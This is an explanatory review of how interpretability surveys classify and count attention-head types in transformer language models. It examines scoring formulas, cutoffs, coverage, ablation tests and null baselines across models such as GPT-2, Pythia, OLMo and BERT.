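# Counting attention head types: thresholds, coverage and unclassified heads in whole-model surveys

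## What a survey of attention heads measures

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that use parallel units called attention heads to move information from one place in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study closely, has 144 heads, and the newer Mistral-7B has 1,024. Some heads behave in recognisable ways, such as attending almost entirely to the preceding word, and researchers have named types after these behaviours. An automated survey scores every head in a model for several of these behaviours, applies a cutoff, and reports how many heads belong to each type. For example, *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) counted 11 previous-token heads and 16 induction heads in GPT-2 small. How far such counts reflect the model rather than the tests depends on how the survey scores heads and sets its cutoffs.

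### Inside an attention head

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position. Every layer adds its output to these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel from which later components read what earlier ones wrote. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each possible next token.

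Each head has four matrices, Q, K, V and O, which training fixes. At position i, whose vector is x(i), the head computes a query, Q x(i), and compares it with a key, K x(j), at every position j up to and including i. A function called softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one (in practice after division by a constant):

A(i, j) = softmax over j of [ Q x(i) · K x(j) ]

These weights are the head's attention pattern. The head then takes a value, V x(j), from each position, mixes the values in the proportions of the pattern, and multiplies the mixture by O:

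output(i) = O × Σⱼ A(i, j) V x(j)

The model adds this output to the residual stream at position i. Queries and keys determine where the head reads, while values and the output matrix determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts are separable, so one can freeze a head's attention pattern and study the rest on its own. Two heads with the same pattern can therefore write different things, and a survey based only on patterns will count them as one type.

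A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it cannot attend to nothing. When no earlier token is relevant, most of the weight tends to land on the first token or another position with little content, which researchers call an attention sink. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels and found that 60% of all attention went to sinks, counting newlines and the first 64 positions as sinks. At the two layers where Oskin tried it, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the 64 most recent tokens did more damage than switching the head off, which is good evidence that attending to a sink works like switching the head off.

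### The types a reader will meet

If each word and the full stop in "Marta Keller came late. Marta" is one token, a previous-token head at the second "Marta" attends to the full stop just before it. At the same position, a duplicate-token head attends to the first "Marta". An induction head attends to "Keller", the token that followed "Marta" last time, and makes "Keller" more likely to come next. A first-token head attends to the first token of the input. Here that is the same "Marta" the duplicate-token head attends to, which is one reason researchers use longer inputs.

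Induction takes two heads working in sequence. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head writes into the residual stream at "Keller" the information that "Marta" came before it. The induction head's query at the second "Marta" then matches that information, and the head reads from "Keller". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and whose output raises that token's logit (copying).

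The category of name-mover heads comes from a study of one task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three name-mover heads attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

### From a list of types to a count

A survey starts with a list of head types. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, scores heads for six: induction, previous-token, duplicate-token, first-token, self (attention to the current position) and local (attention two to five positions back). *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), a study of a model with 192 heads, uses four scores. Neither list includes name movers, and *Through the Bottleneck* also has no score for duplicate-token heads, so any in that model would have been missed or labelled as another type.

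Induction scores are usually computed on a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. Olsson and colleagues explain that in ordinary prose a head might attend to a plausible next word just because it is plausible, and that random tokens rule this out. But exact repetition is a narrow test. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) computed the induction score on ordinary text instead. They describe a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", matching the rhyme, which a score based on repeated tokens does not count.

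The choice of inputs can also make a head appear to fit a label when it doesn't. Balogh searched for heads that test whether the current token has occurred before, and one of the four candidates attended to repeated words 51 times as strongly as to a baseline position. Balogh then kept the input at 200 tokens and varied only the number of different tokens. The candidate attended to the earlier text just as readily when the probe token was new. Its apparent sensitivity to the number of different tokens had come from the length of the inputs in the earlier tests, and Balogh removed the label.

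With types and inputs in hand, the researcher computes a score for every head. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a typical formula for induction. The input is N tokens repeated once, so that a token at position i in the second copy first occurred at position i − N, and the token after that occurrence stands at i − N + 1. The score is the average attention between the two:

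score = 1/(N − 1) × Σ A(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

For the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, this score averages the attention from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and so on up to the attention from the second D to the first E. A head that always put all its attention on those targets would score 1. In that study, N is 1,000.

The scores form a continuum, as Olsson and colleagues note of their own, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. The choice matters more for some head types than for others. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that three duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small score far above all the others, whereas previous-token and induction scores fall off gradually, with no obvious cutoff.

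A labelling rule then determines which type, if any, is given to a head that does well on several scores. Xu gives each head the type with the highest selectivity (the head's attention to that type's target positions divided by a baseline), provided that ratio exceeds 30. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a head's best score must pass a cutoff and also beat its next-best score by a factor of 1.5, after adjustment for the different cutoffs, so a head with two similarly high scores gets no label. The last step, counting the labels, is the only one that involves no judgement.

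### Reading patterns, outputs or weights

All the scores so far are computed from the attention pattern, so they take little compute but don't measure what the head writes. Olsson and colleagues pair their pattern score, for prefix matching, with a copying score computed from the head's output. They feed the model 25 random tokens, convert what the head writes into its direct effect on the logits, and measure how much of the increase in logits goes to the token the head is attending to. Heads with a positive prefix-matching score tend to have a positive copying score too, most clearly at the top of the range. A survey that skips the copying test relies on this tendency, which may have exceptions.

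Other detectors run no text through the model. Elhage and colleagues multiply a head's value and output matrices by the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. This gives a table of how attending to each token would change the logit of every token. Positive eigenvalues of the table suggest copying, because they mean that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy. They do not treat the measure as proof, since a head whose table has only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logit of some token it attends to.

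Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the idea to 20 relations, such as country to capital. A head's score for a relation is the share of known pairs for which the table ranks the right answer near the top for the given word (among the first 10 tokens in most of the models). A head gets the relation's label if it scores at least 15%, a cutoff they chose after comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones. Because the score is based on weights, it measures what a head would write if it attended to a word, but not whether it ever does. For country to capital in Llama-3.1 8B, the score correlates at 0.85 with what the heads write when the model runs. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation is 0.67, and it drops to 0.36 when the heads can attend to the surrounding prompt.

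### Three claims behind one label

Someone who calls a head an induction head may be claiming that it shows a pattern (on certain inputs, it attends to certain positions), that it performs a function (its output has the effect its name suggests), or that it is needed for some task (the model does worse without it). Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

The name movers' attention pattern and function are about as well established as anything in this field, yet the model can do without these heads. Wang and colleagues measured the pattern and found that the heads put 0.59 of their attention, on average, on the correct name. To test the function, they computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But when they knocked out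 all the name movers at once, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured in logits, fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function.

Removing high-scoring heads sometimes has a large effect. When Elhelo and Geva removed the heads that scored highest for the country-to-capital relation, one model's accuracy on questions about capitals fell from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. For induction heads, the effect is intermediate and varies by model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating (disabling) the five heads with the highest induction scores eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' gain from seeing a passage a second time.

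Function can also change with the task. In the sentences about Mary and John, the induction heads show the usual induction attention pattern, but Wang and colleagues found that later heads use their output as a pointer to the position where the repeated name first appeared. A first-token label barely describes function. If heads attend to the first token when they are inactive, the label may mark a head whose actual function was never triggered by the chosen inputs.

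### Prevalence, coverage and causal pass rate

Three numbers summarise a survey, and they can be defined using an invented model with ten heads. The table gives each head's average attention to the positions targeted by each of four head types. No head passes the cutoff of 0.30 for more than one type. The last column shows whether disabling the head makes the model worse at continuing repeated text.

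| Head | Previous-token | Induction | First-token | Duplicate-token | Removal harms the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 | no |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.61 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.03 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.01 | not tested |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.02 | yes |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.05 | no |
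| 8 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | not tested |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.44 | not tested |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.06 | not tested |

Suppose the survey has detectors for only the previous-token, induction and first-token types. Prevalence is the share of all heads that receive a given label, so induction heads (6 and 7) have a prevalence of 20%, as do the other two types. Coverage is the share of heads that receive at least one label, here 60%. Heads 3, 8, 9 and 10 are unclassified, but they may still contribute to the model's output, since nobody has tested what happens without them.

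The causal pass rate is the share of tested, labelled heads whose removal harms the relevant task. To count as a pass, the harm should exceed that from disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) adds that the comparison should use data not used to select the heads. Two of the four tested heads pass, a rate of 50%. This figure depends on the denominator, since the same two heads are a third of the labelled heads and a fifth of all heads in the model.

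Adding the duplicate-token detector labels heads 3 and 9 and raises coverage from 60% to 80%, although the model's weights have not changed. If each head receives only its highest-scoring type, a new detector can also change the labels of heads that already had one, so adding a detector for another type may change the measured prevalence of induction heads.

The same thing happens in real surveys. Balogh's 11 previous-token and 16 induction heads cover 19% of GPT-2 small. Adding the three heads that passed the new test for repeated tokens, none of which had a label before, brings coverage to 21% (own calculation from Balogh's counts). Xu labelled 28 of 30 heads picked out by a separate measure in a model of similar size, and half of the 28 are "self" heads. Without the "self" detector, the number of labelled heads could have been as low as 14, though some of the "self" heads might have qualified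 as another type. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) uses a procedure with no cutoff that sorts every head into one of three classes and puts ambiguous cases in a class called "reset", so its coverage is 100% for any model, including one with random weights.

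## How the choice of cutoff changes the count

In the invented ten-head model above, heads 6 and 7 put 0.58 and 0.36 of their attention on the induction target, and no other head puts more than 0.04 there. Any cutoff between 0.05 and 0.36 gives two induction heads, and a cutoff of 0.50 gives one. A rule that labels the three highest scorers also includes head 10, which scores 0.04. Researchers use all of these rules on real models, where the scores are rarely so far apart.

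### Four kinds of cutoff

An absolute cutoff sets how strongly a head must show the behaviour, using a fixed score such as an attention weight of 0.1. Any number of heads may pass, from none to every head in the model. Its weakness is that the same weight means different things on inputs of different lengths. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* computes the induction score on a sequence of 1,000 tokens repeated once. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026), a study of speech recognisers built on language models, uses 50 tokens repeated once. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.0007 on the long input and 0.014 on the short one (own calculation). A score of 0.1 is therefore about 140 times an even share in the first study and 7 times in the second.

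With a relative cutoff, the attention a head needs to pass depends on the length of the input. The researcher divides the score by a baseline, such as the even share, and requires the result to be at least a fixed number, such as 50. The cutoff still doesn't fix how many heads pass. With a cutoff of 50 times the even share, no head could pass on a 40-token input, since even a head with all its attention on the target has only 40 times the even share.

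A quantile cutoff labels a fixed share of the heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses one to check whether its "opinion heads", which respond to a cue naming an answer, are just induction heads. It gives all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a prefix-matching score and a copying score, and sets a cutoff at the 95th percentile of each. About 51 heads pass each cutoff, and about 51 would also pass in a model with random weights. The cutoffs don't fix how many heads pass both. Seven did, compared with the two or three expected if the scores were unrelated (own calculation). None of the ten leading opinion heads is among the seven, but the strict cutoffs make this result more likely, because when fewer heads qualify as induction heads, any other group is less likely to overlap with them.

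A top-k cutoff fixes the number of heads counted. The SLAM-ASR study ranks heads by prefix matching and defines the k highest as the induction heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* considers only the ten highest scorers of each type when it labels previous-token and induction heads in GPT-2 small, because both types were much more numerous than duplicate-token heads. Balogh's counts for the same model, 11 and 16, both exceed that limit. A top-k rule is reasonable when a researcher wants a few good examples of a type to experiment on, but it doesn't measure how common the type is, because the researcher sets k before counting.

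Taking a fixed number of top heads also hides differences between models. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for name-mover heads in three models of about a billion parameters and took the top five in each. Each head's score was its attention to the correct name divided by its attention to the other name. The top five scores ranged from 19.9 down to 4.7 in Pythia 1B, 4.3 to 2.3 in OLMo 1B, and 7.7 to 2.2 in OLMoE, so Pythia's fifth head scored higher than OLMo's first. A cutoff of 4 on this ratio would have given at least five name movers in Pythia, one in OLMo and two in OLMoE (own calculation).

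Studies often combine these rules. In the same paper, Xu looks for heads that attend to the repeated name and suppress it ("S-Inhibition" heads). A candidate must give that name an attention weight of at least 0.1 (an absolute cutoff) and at least twice the attention it gives the other name (a relative cutoff). Xu then keeps the top five. The fifth-ranked head clears both cutoffs comfortably in all three models, with weights of 0.17 or more, so the top-k rule determines the size of the group.

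### A relative score in detail

*Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the paper in which Xu scores heads for six types, applies one relative score to several models and reports what happens when the cutoff moves. The models are:

| Model | Attention heads | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| TS-51M, trained six times | 128 | TinyStories, with an added recall task |
| GPT-2 124M | 144 | FineWeb |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | The Pile |
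| Pythia 410M | 384 | The Pile |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | The Pile |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | DCLM |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | DCLM |

The numbers in the model names are parameter counts. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. GPT-2 124M has the same design as GPT-2 small but is a separate model trained on different text, so its head-type counts are not comparable with Balogh's.

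For every model except TS-51M, the input is a set of 2,000 sequences, each 256 tokens long. A sequence consists of filler, a random pair A B, more filler, and A again. Xu measures each head's attention from the last position, the second A, to the targets of the six types. The induction target is B, and the duplicate-token target is the first A. The paper prints this formula, in which T is the number of tokens and k the number of target positions:

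selectivity = (attention to the target positions) ÷ 1/(T − k)

For a single target in a 256-token input, the baseline is 1/255, or about 0.004. Xu requires 30 times the baseline for any label, 50 times for the induction-head group and 100 times for the previous-token group, where scores tend to be higher. By the printed formula, these cutoffs correspond to attention weights of 0.118, 0.196 and 0.392 (own calculation). A head can therefore count as an induction head while about 80% of its attention goes elsewhere.

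### Scores above the maximum

A head can put at most all of its attention on the target, so under the printed formula no score on this input can exceed 255. But Xu reports a first-token score of 287×, an induction score of 681×, a previous-token score of 27,776× and, for one head in Pythia 1B, a previous-token score of about 98 million. These scores must use a different baseline, most likely the attention each head actually gives to non-target positions.

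Several details support this reading. A companion paper, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), restates the score as target attention over a "uniform-other baseline" and adds that in a barely trained Pythia 1B the baseline attention is too small for 16-bit numbers to represent, which leaves the ratio undefined. A constant baseline of 1/255 could not be too small to represent. More direct evidence comes from tests in which TS-51M had to recall a code word from earlier in the text. One head put 0.268 of its attention on the code word and scored 95×, and another put 0.146 there and scored 42×. With a constant baseline, the first score would be 1.8 times the second, like the attention weights. It is 2.3 times the second, so the baseline must have been lower for the head that attended more to the code word.

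If the baseline is the average over all non-target positions, and A is the attention on the target, the score becomes:

selectivity = A ÷ [(1 − A)/(T − k)] = (T − k) × A/(1 − A)

As A approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and the score grows without limit. The table compares the two baselines for a single target in a 256-token input (own calculation).

| Attention on the target | Score with the printed baseline | Score with the measured baseline |
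|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 26× | 28× |
| 0.20 | 51× | 64× |
| 0.50 | 128× | 255× |
| 0.90 | 230× | 2,295× |
| 0.99 | 252× | 25,245× |
| 0.999 | 255× | 254,745× |

On the measured baseline, the head with a score of 27,776× puts about 99.1% of its attention on the preceding token. The two strongest previous-token heads in Pythia 1B score about 98 million and 1.1 million, although their attention to that token differs only slightly, at 99.9997% and 99.98%. Scores exaggerate differences in attention only mildly at the cutoffs. On the measured baseline, a score of 30× requires an attention weight of 0.105, 50× requires 0.164, and 100× requires 0.282.

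The inflation described so far does little harm to the counts because the score still rises with A, so the heads stay in the same order and each cutoff still corresponds to a definite attention weight. This no longer holds if the baseline leaves out the targets of the other types, in particular the first token. The term "uniform-other" could mean a baseline with or without those targets. A head might put 0.90 of its attention on the first token, 0.02 on the induction target, and the remaining 0.08 evenly on the other 254 positions. Its induction score is 5× if the baseline includes the first token and 64× if it doesn't, and at 64× it passes as an induction head with 2% of its attention on the target (own calculation). In the three billion-parameter models, between 54% and 78% of heads have first-token as their best type, so the choice of baseline could matter for a lot of heads.

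The cutoffs are also stricter for some types than for others. Xu defines the local score as the mean attention over four positions, so a head needs 0.48 of its attention in that window to score 30× the printed baseline, or 0.32 to score 30× the measured one, compared with 0.12 or 0.11 for a type with one target (own calculation). Xu classified 30 leading heads in each of three models and labelled none of them local. Those models may have no strong local heads, but the definition also makes it hard for a head to qualify.

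The input position at which attention is measured matters for the same reason. At position 50, a head can attend to few tokens, so a 30× cutoff requires an attention weight of 0.38 even with the measured baseline. Xu labelled 23 self and previous-token heads of GPT-2 124M at five positions, and 18 kept their label at all five. Xu attributes most of the changes to confusion between the two types, but the cutoff's varying strictness across positions may also have contributed.

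### The same scores at different cutoffs

For induction, Xu lowered the cutoff in steps, removed every head above it, and measured how often the model still predicted B after the second A. The table gives the results for four models, with each count also shown as a share of the model's heads (own calculation).

| Model | Accuracy before removal | Cutoff | Induction heads | Share of all heads | Accuracy after removal |
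|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 3.7% | 100× | 8 | 2.1% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 410M | 3.7% | 50× | 11 | 2.9% | 0% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 50× | 3 | 2.3% | 0.25% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 30× | 6 | 4.7% | 0.05% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 10× | 11 | 8.6% | 0% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 100× | 2 | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 50× | 3 | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 100× | 3 | 1.2% | about 0.05% |
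| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 50× | 4 | 1.6% | 0% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 30× | 4 | 1.6% | 0% |

Pythia 1B has three induction heads or eleven, depending on the cutoff. The companion paper uses a lower cutoff of about 2×, based on scores for randomly placed targets, and Xu finds 33 heads above it, a quarter of the model's heads. The cutoff also determines whether Pythia 1B has more induction heads than OLMoE. At 50×, Pythia 1B has three and OLMoE has four, but at 30× Pythia 1B has six and OLMoE still has four.

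Lowering the cutoff from 50× to 10× raises the count of induction heads in Pythia 1B from 3 to 11. Xu reports the same range across models from 124 million parameters up to OLMoE, and concludes that induction takes only a few heads and that their number doesn't grow in proportion to the total number of heads. This may well be right for very selective heads, but extending it to induction heads in general would require a similar sweep of cutoffs in every model.

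The choice of cutoff also affects comparisons between head types. Xu finds eight or nine previous-token heads in each of the three billion-parameter models, and calls that group two to four times the size of the induction group. But this comparison uses a cutoff of 100× for previous-token heads and 50× for induction heads. At 50×, Pythia 1B has 13 previous-token heads, OLMo has 11 and OLMoE has 12. Using 50× for both types raises the ratio in Pythia 1B from 2.7 to 4.3 (own calculation). A higher cutoff is defensible for a type whose scores run higher, but the ratio of the two counts then depends partly on how much higher the researcher sets it.

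A count can vary even when the cutoff is fixed. For GPT-2 124M at 50×, Xu's paper lists five induction heads by name in one place and gives the total as six in another.

### Gaps and continua

Let N(c) be the number of heads that score at least c. As c rises, N falls by one each time c passes a head's score and stays level in between, so the count is stable over a range of cutoffs exactly when no head scores within that range. If a wide gap separates the high-scoring heads from the rest, researchers who choose different cutoffs within the gap will get the same count, and it is fair to treat that count as a fact about the model, given the score and the inputs. If the scores form a continuum, each choice of c gives a different count, and no choice is better justified than the others.

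In GPT-2 small, the three duplicate-token heads score far above all the others, leaving a gap, while the scores of Pythia 1B's induction heads form a continuum. OLMoE falls between the two. Xu writes that any cutoff from 30× to 100× picks out the same four heads and calls this the clearest separation among the models. But only three heads pass at 100× in the paper's own plot, so the gap is demonstrated only from 30× to 50×.

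A gap of that width is weak evidence of a difference in kind when there are so few heads. If four heads were scattered evenly on a logarithmic scale between 50× and 200×, and the scatter continued at the same density below 50×, the expected number of heads between 30× and 50× would be one or two, but that range would be empty about 23% of the time (own calculation). OLMoE's scores could therefore come from a continuum that happens to be empty there. The next head down that Xu mentions scores 20×. It was an induction head earlier in training but later became a first-token head, and removing it at the end of training made almost no difference. This suggests that the four heads above the gap do differ in kind from at least one head below it.

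OLMo has two heads above 100× and a third at 56×. A cutoff of 60× would therefore give two induction heads, while Xu's cutoff of 50× gives three. Nothing about the model favours either cutoff, although the two strongest heads would qualify under any reasonable one.

A head whose score drifts back and forth across the cutoff during training will also appear to join and leave the type. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu reports that the strongest induction head of Pythia 1B scores 172×, 151×, 148× and 182× at four successive points in training. It stays above the paper's 50× cutoff throughout, but with a cutoff of 150× it would drop out and come back, with little change in what it does. Xu notes that some heads hover similarly near 50×, and so tests whether the paper's main finding about turnover holds at other cutoffs. The paper finds that the heads that first pass the induction cutoff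 are mostly not the ones that pass it at the end. Xu measures the overlap by dividing the number of heads in both groups by the number in either. This ratio is about 0.3 in all three models at 50× and stays between 0.2 and 0.5 for cutoffs from 30× to 100×. The turnover is therefore not an artifact of the 50× cutoff, although the number of induction heads counted at any given moment still depends on the cutoff chosen.

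Some researchers don't use a cutoff. Luger and colleagues' tool, HeadVis, places every head on a scatter plot of scores the user selects, and the user starts with the heads at the extremes. The plot clearly shows whether there is a gap in the scores. It doesn't give a prevalence figure, but if the scores form a continuum, the plot may be a more accurate way to report the result than a count.

### Setting the cutoff by ablation

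If the scores have no natural cutoff, the model's behaviour might provide one. One can remove heads in descending order of score and place the cutoff where removing more has no further effect. Xu arrived at 50× this way in Pythia 410M, where removing the 11 heads above that cutoff reduced accuracy on the repeated pair to zero. Xu then used the same cutoff for the billion-parameter models, and a later sweep on each of them tested whether it carried over.

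The 50× cutoff carried over well as a way to find the most important heads. Removing the heads above it produced 94% of the full effect in Pythia 1B, 95% in OLMo and 100% in OLMoE. It worked less well for counting heads, because the best cutoff was between 10× and 30× for Pythia 1B, 100× or higher for OLMo, and between 30× and 50× for OLMoE. In Pythia 1B, the three heads above 50× account for 94% of the effect and the next eight account for the remaining 6%, so counting heads until the effect is complete gives 11 heads instead of three.

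The last few per cent are also hard to measure, because these models rarely predict B correctly even when intact. On 2,000 sequences, the accuracies for Pythia 1B correspond to 81 correct predictions for the intact model, 5 with three heads removed, 1 with six removed, and none with eleven removed (own calculation). The difference between counting six induction heads and counting eleven is therefore one sequence. In Pythia 410M, the difference between counting 8 and counting 11 is two sequences.

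A more basic difficulty is that accuracy cannot fall below zero. Once it is at zero, or one correct prediction away, removing more heads can't measurably lower it, whatever those heads do. Removing OLMo's third induction head changed nothing, but removing the first two had already left only one correct prediction out of 2,000. The method gives the smallest group of top-scoring heads whose removal breaks the task, but other heads may also take part in it.

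Breaking the task also doesn't show that the group consists of the right heads. Removing the eight previous-token heads of Pythia 1B also brings accuracy to zero, although none of them is among its induction heads, because induction heads depend on what previous-token heads write. Xu describes a duplicate-token head in OLMoE that also matters for the task, although its induction score never exceeds 1×. Removing it alone lowers accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads from the same layer. An induction-score cutoff low enough to include this head would include a large part of the model.

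The cutoff also depends on what the researcher measures. When Xu removed the S-Inhibition heads from OLMoE, the model chose the right name about as often as before, but the right name's logit lead over the wrong name fell from 3.95 to 0.95. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that these heads have no effect and set a cutoff that excluded them all.

Ablation is more informative when researchers report the effect for a range of group sizes. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* does this by removing heads cumulatively in order of induction score, which shows how quickly the effect levels off. This design still needs a cutoff for the comparison group. The SLAM-ASR study draws its random heads from the same layers as the top k but excludes only the top k, so the head ranked just below k may end up among the controls. If k is too small, some controls are induction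 heads, and the difference between the two groups shrinks. *Temporal Dependencies* avoids this by excluding the 300 highest-scoring heads from its random group.

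## Telling a high score from chance

A head with no special behaviour must still put its attention somewhere, so it scores above zero for almost every type. A cutoff is informative only if such a head would rarely reach it. Researchers check this with a null baseline, which is the set of scores they would expect from such a head. They may assume that the head spreads its attention evenly, that its weights are random, or that it treats the target position like any other. These assumptions give different baselines, so a head can score above one but not another.

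### Even attention

As with the induction scores above, the previous-token score of a head that attends evenly falls as the input gets longer. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) studies small transformers on sequences of random vectors, some only 8 positions long. Before training, their heads attend almost evenly to earlier positions, so at position t the preceding position gets about 1/(t − 1) of the attention. An untrained head's average score is therefore about 0.37 over positions 2 to 8, and about 0.05 over 100 positions (own calculation).

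*What Survives the Reset* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if its score exceeds 0.3 and as a previous-token head if its score exceeds 0.5. A previous-token score of 0.5 is almost ten times what uniform attention would give on a 100-token input, but only 1.35 times what it would give on an 8-token input.

### A significance test for the heads of BERT

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, built even attention into their score and added a significance test. They studied the 144 heads of BERT, a 2018 language model whose heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. For each role they defined a "sieve", the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to. The sieve contains nearby tokens for a local head, grammatically related tokens for a syntactic head, tokens in the same sentence for a block head, and the markers that BERT places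 around sentences for a delimiter head. The score is:

sieve bias = (average attention to tokens in the sieve) ÷ (average attention to all tokens in the input)

A head's attention weights sum to one, so the divisor for an input of N tokens is 1/N. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1, and a head that puts all its attention on a sieve of k tokens scores N/k.

Scores vary between inputs, and a few extreme ones can inflate an average. Pande and colleagues therefore computed each head's score on 1,000 inputs from each of four language tasks and tested whether its true mean was above 3:

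z = (average score − 3) ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √1,000)

A head receives the role if z is above about 1.64, which corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. If the true mean were 3, an average this high would occur less than 5% of the time. The test is one-tailed because only high scores count as evidence for the role.

They gave two reasons for a cutoff of 3. The mean score over all heads, roles and inputs was about 2.8, and 3 is the next whole number. With that cutoff, only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, so almost every head either clearly passed or clearly failed.

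Neither reason shows that 3 is the right cutoff. The mean of 2.8 comes from a trained model, while the chance level is 1. If training had made every head more selective, the mean would have been higher, and so would the cutoff under the same rule.

The verdicts are clear mostly because the sample is large. With 1,000 inputs, a p-value falls between 0.05 and 0.95 only if the head's average is within 0.052 standard deviations of the cutoff. For a cutoff of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, that range is 2.90 to 3.10. If the averages were spread evenly from 0 to 12, with no gap, about 1.7% of them would fall in that range, and the share would be the same for a cutoff of 2, 5 or 8. With 25 inputs, the share would be 11% (own calculation). To show that 3 falls in a natural gap, one would have to find fewer unclear cases there than at other cutoffs.

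The test also changes few labels compared with a plain rule of "average above 3". Pande and colleagues show one head whose average reaches 3 but which fails the test. An average above 3 always gives a p-value below 0.5, so the test and the plain rule can disagree only when the p-value is between 0.05 and 0.5, which happens in at most 1.8% of cases.

A token in a sentence of n tokens can have a block score of at most N/n, so the average over all the tokens of two sentences can be at most about 2, whatever their lengths (own calculation). Yet Pande and colleagues report block heads at a cutoff of 3 in all three tasks that use sentence pairs, so their scores probably don't follow the printed formula. N may have included padding, the blank tokens that fill short inputs up to a fixed length. A head that attended evenly to the real tokens of a 40-token input padded to 128 would then score 3.2,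 which is above the cutoff.

### Random weights

A second kind of null compares the trained model with one that has random weights. For scores based on attention patterns, this is close to the even-attention null, because untrained heads attend almost evenly. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu measured Pythia 1B after about 2 million of its 300 billion training tokens. The head that would become its strongest induction head scored 1.0×, no better than chance. By the end of training, that head scored 182×, and the share of first-token heads had risen from zero to 57.8%. Training clearly produced these patterns, but a trained head can differ from an untrained one in many ways, such as a general preference for recent tokens. Scoring higher than an untrained head is therefore weak evidence that a head belongs to a specific type.

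Random weights are a harder test for measures of what a model's activations contain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer. But when the paper repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the trained model was not distinguishable from the copies at any layer. A random network passes on some information about the words it receives, and that information was enough for this task. For predicting parts of speech, the trained model beat the random copies only in its middle layers.

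Elhelo and Geva ran a similar check on MAPS, their method for reading relations such as country to capital from a head's weights. To meet its 15% cutoff in GPT-2 XL, a head must rank the capital among its top ten tokens for at least 7 of the 43 country–capital pairs. If the head ranked the roughly 50,000 tokens at random, each pair would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, and the chance of 7 or more successes would be less than one in a billion billion (own calculation).

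Random order is too easy a null to show that 15% is a safe cutoff. Elhelo and Geva worried that the score might reflect similarities between the vectors for related words rather than anything the head had learned. To test this, they kept those vectors and replaced each head's matrix with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the real matrices in its layer. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of the 1,200 random matrices passed for at least one relation, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. In the other five models, no random matrix passed.

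A random matrix might pass partly because the pairs are not independent. For the noun-to-pronoun relation, a matrix that ranked "they" near the top for every input would be right about every plural noun, so one coincidence could produce many correct answers.

If the random matrices are a fair comparison, chance accounts for about 2% of the labelled heads in GPT-2 XL. They may not be entirely fair, because a real head's matrix is the product of two narrow matrices, each 64 numbers wide in GPT-2 XL, and the random ones are not. Products of two narrow random matrices might pass more or less often. Also, for a model with 1,024 heads, zero passes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or three heads (own calculation).

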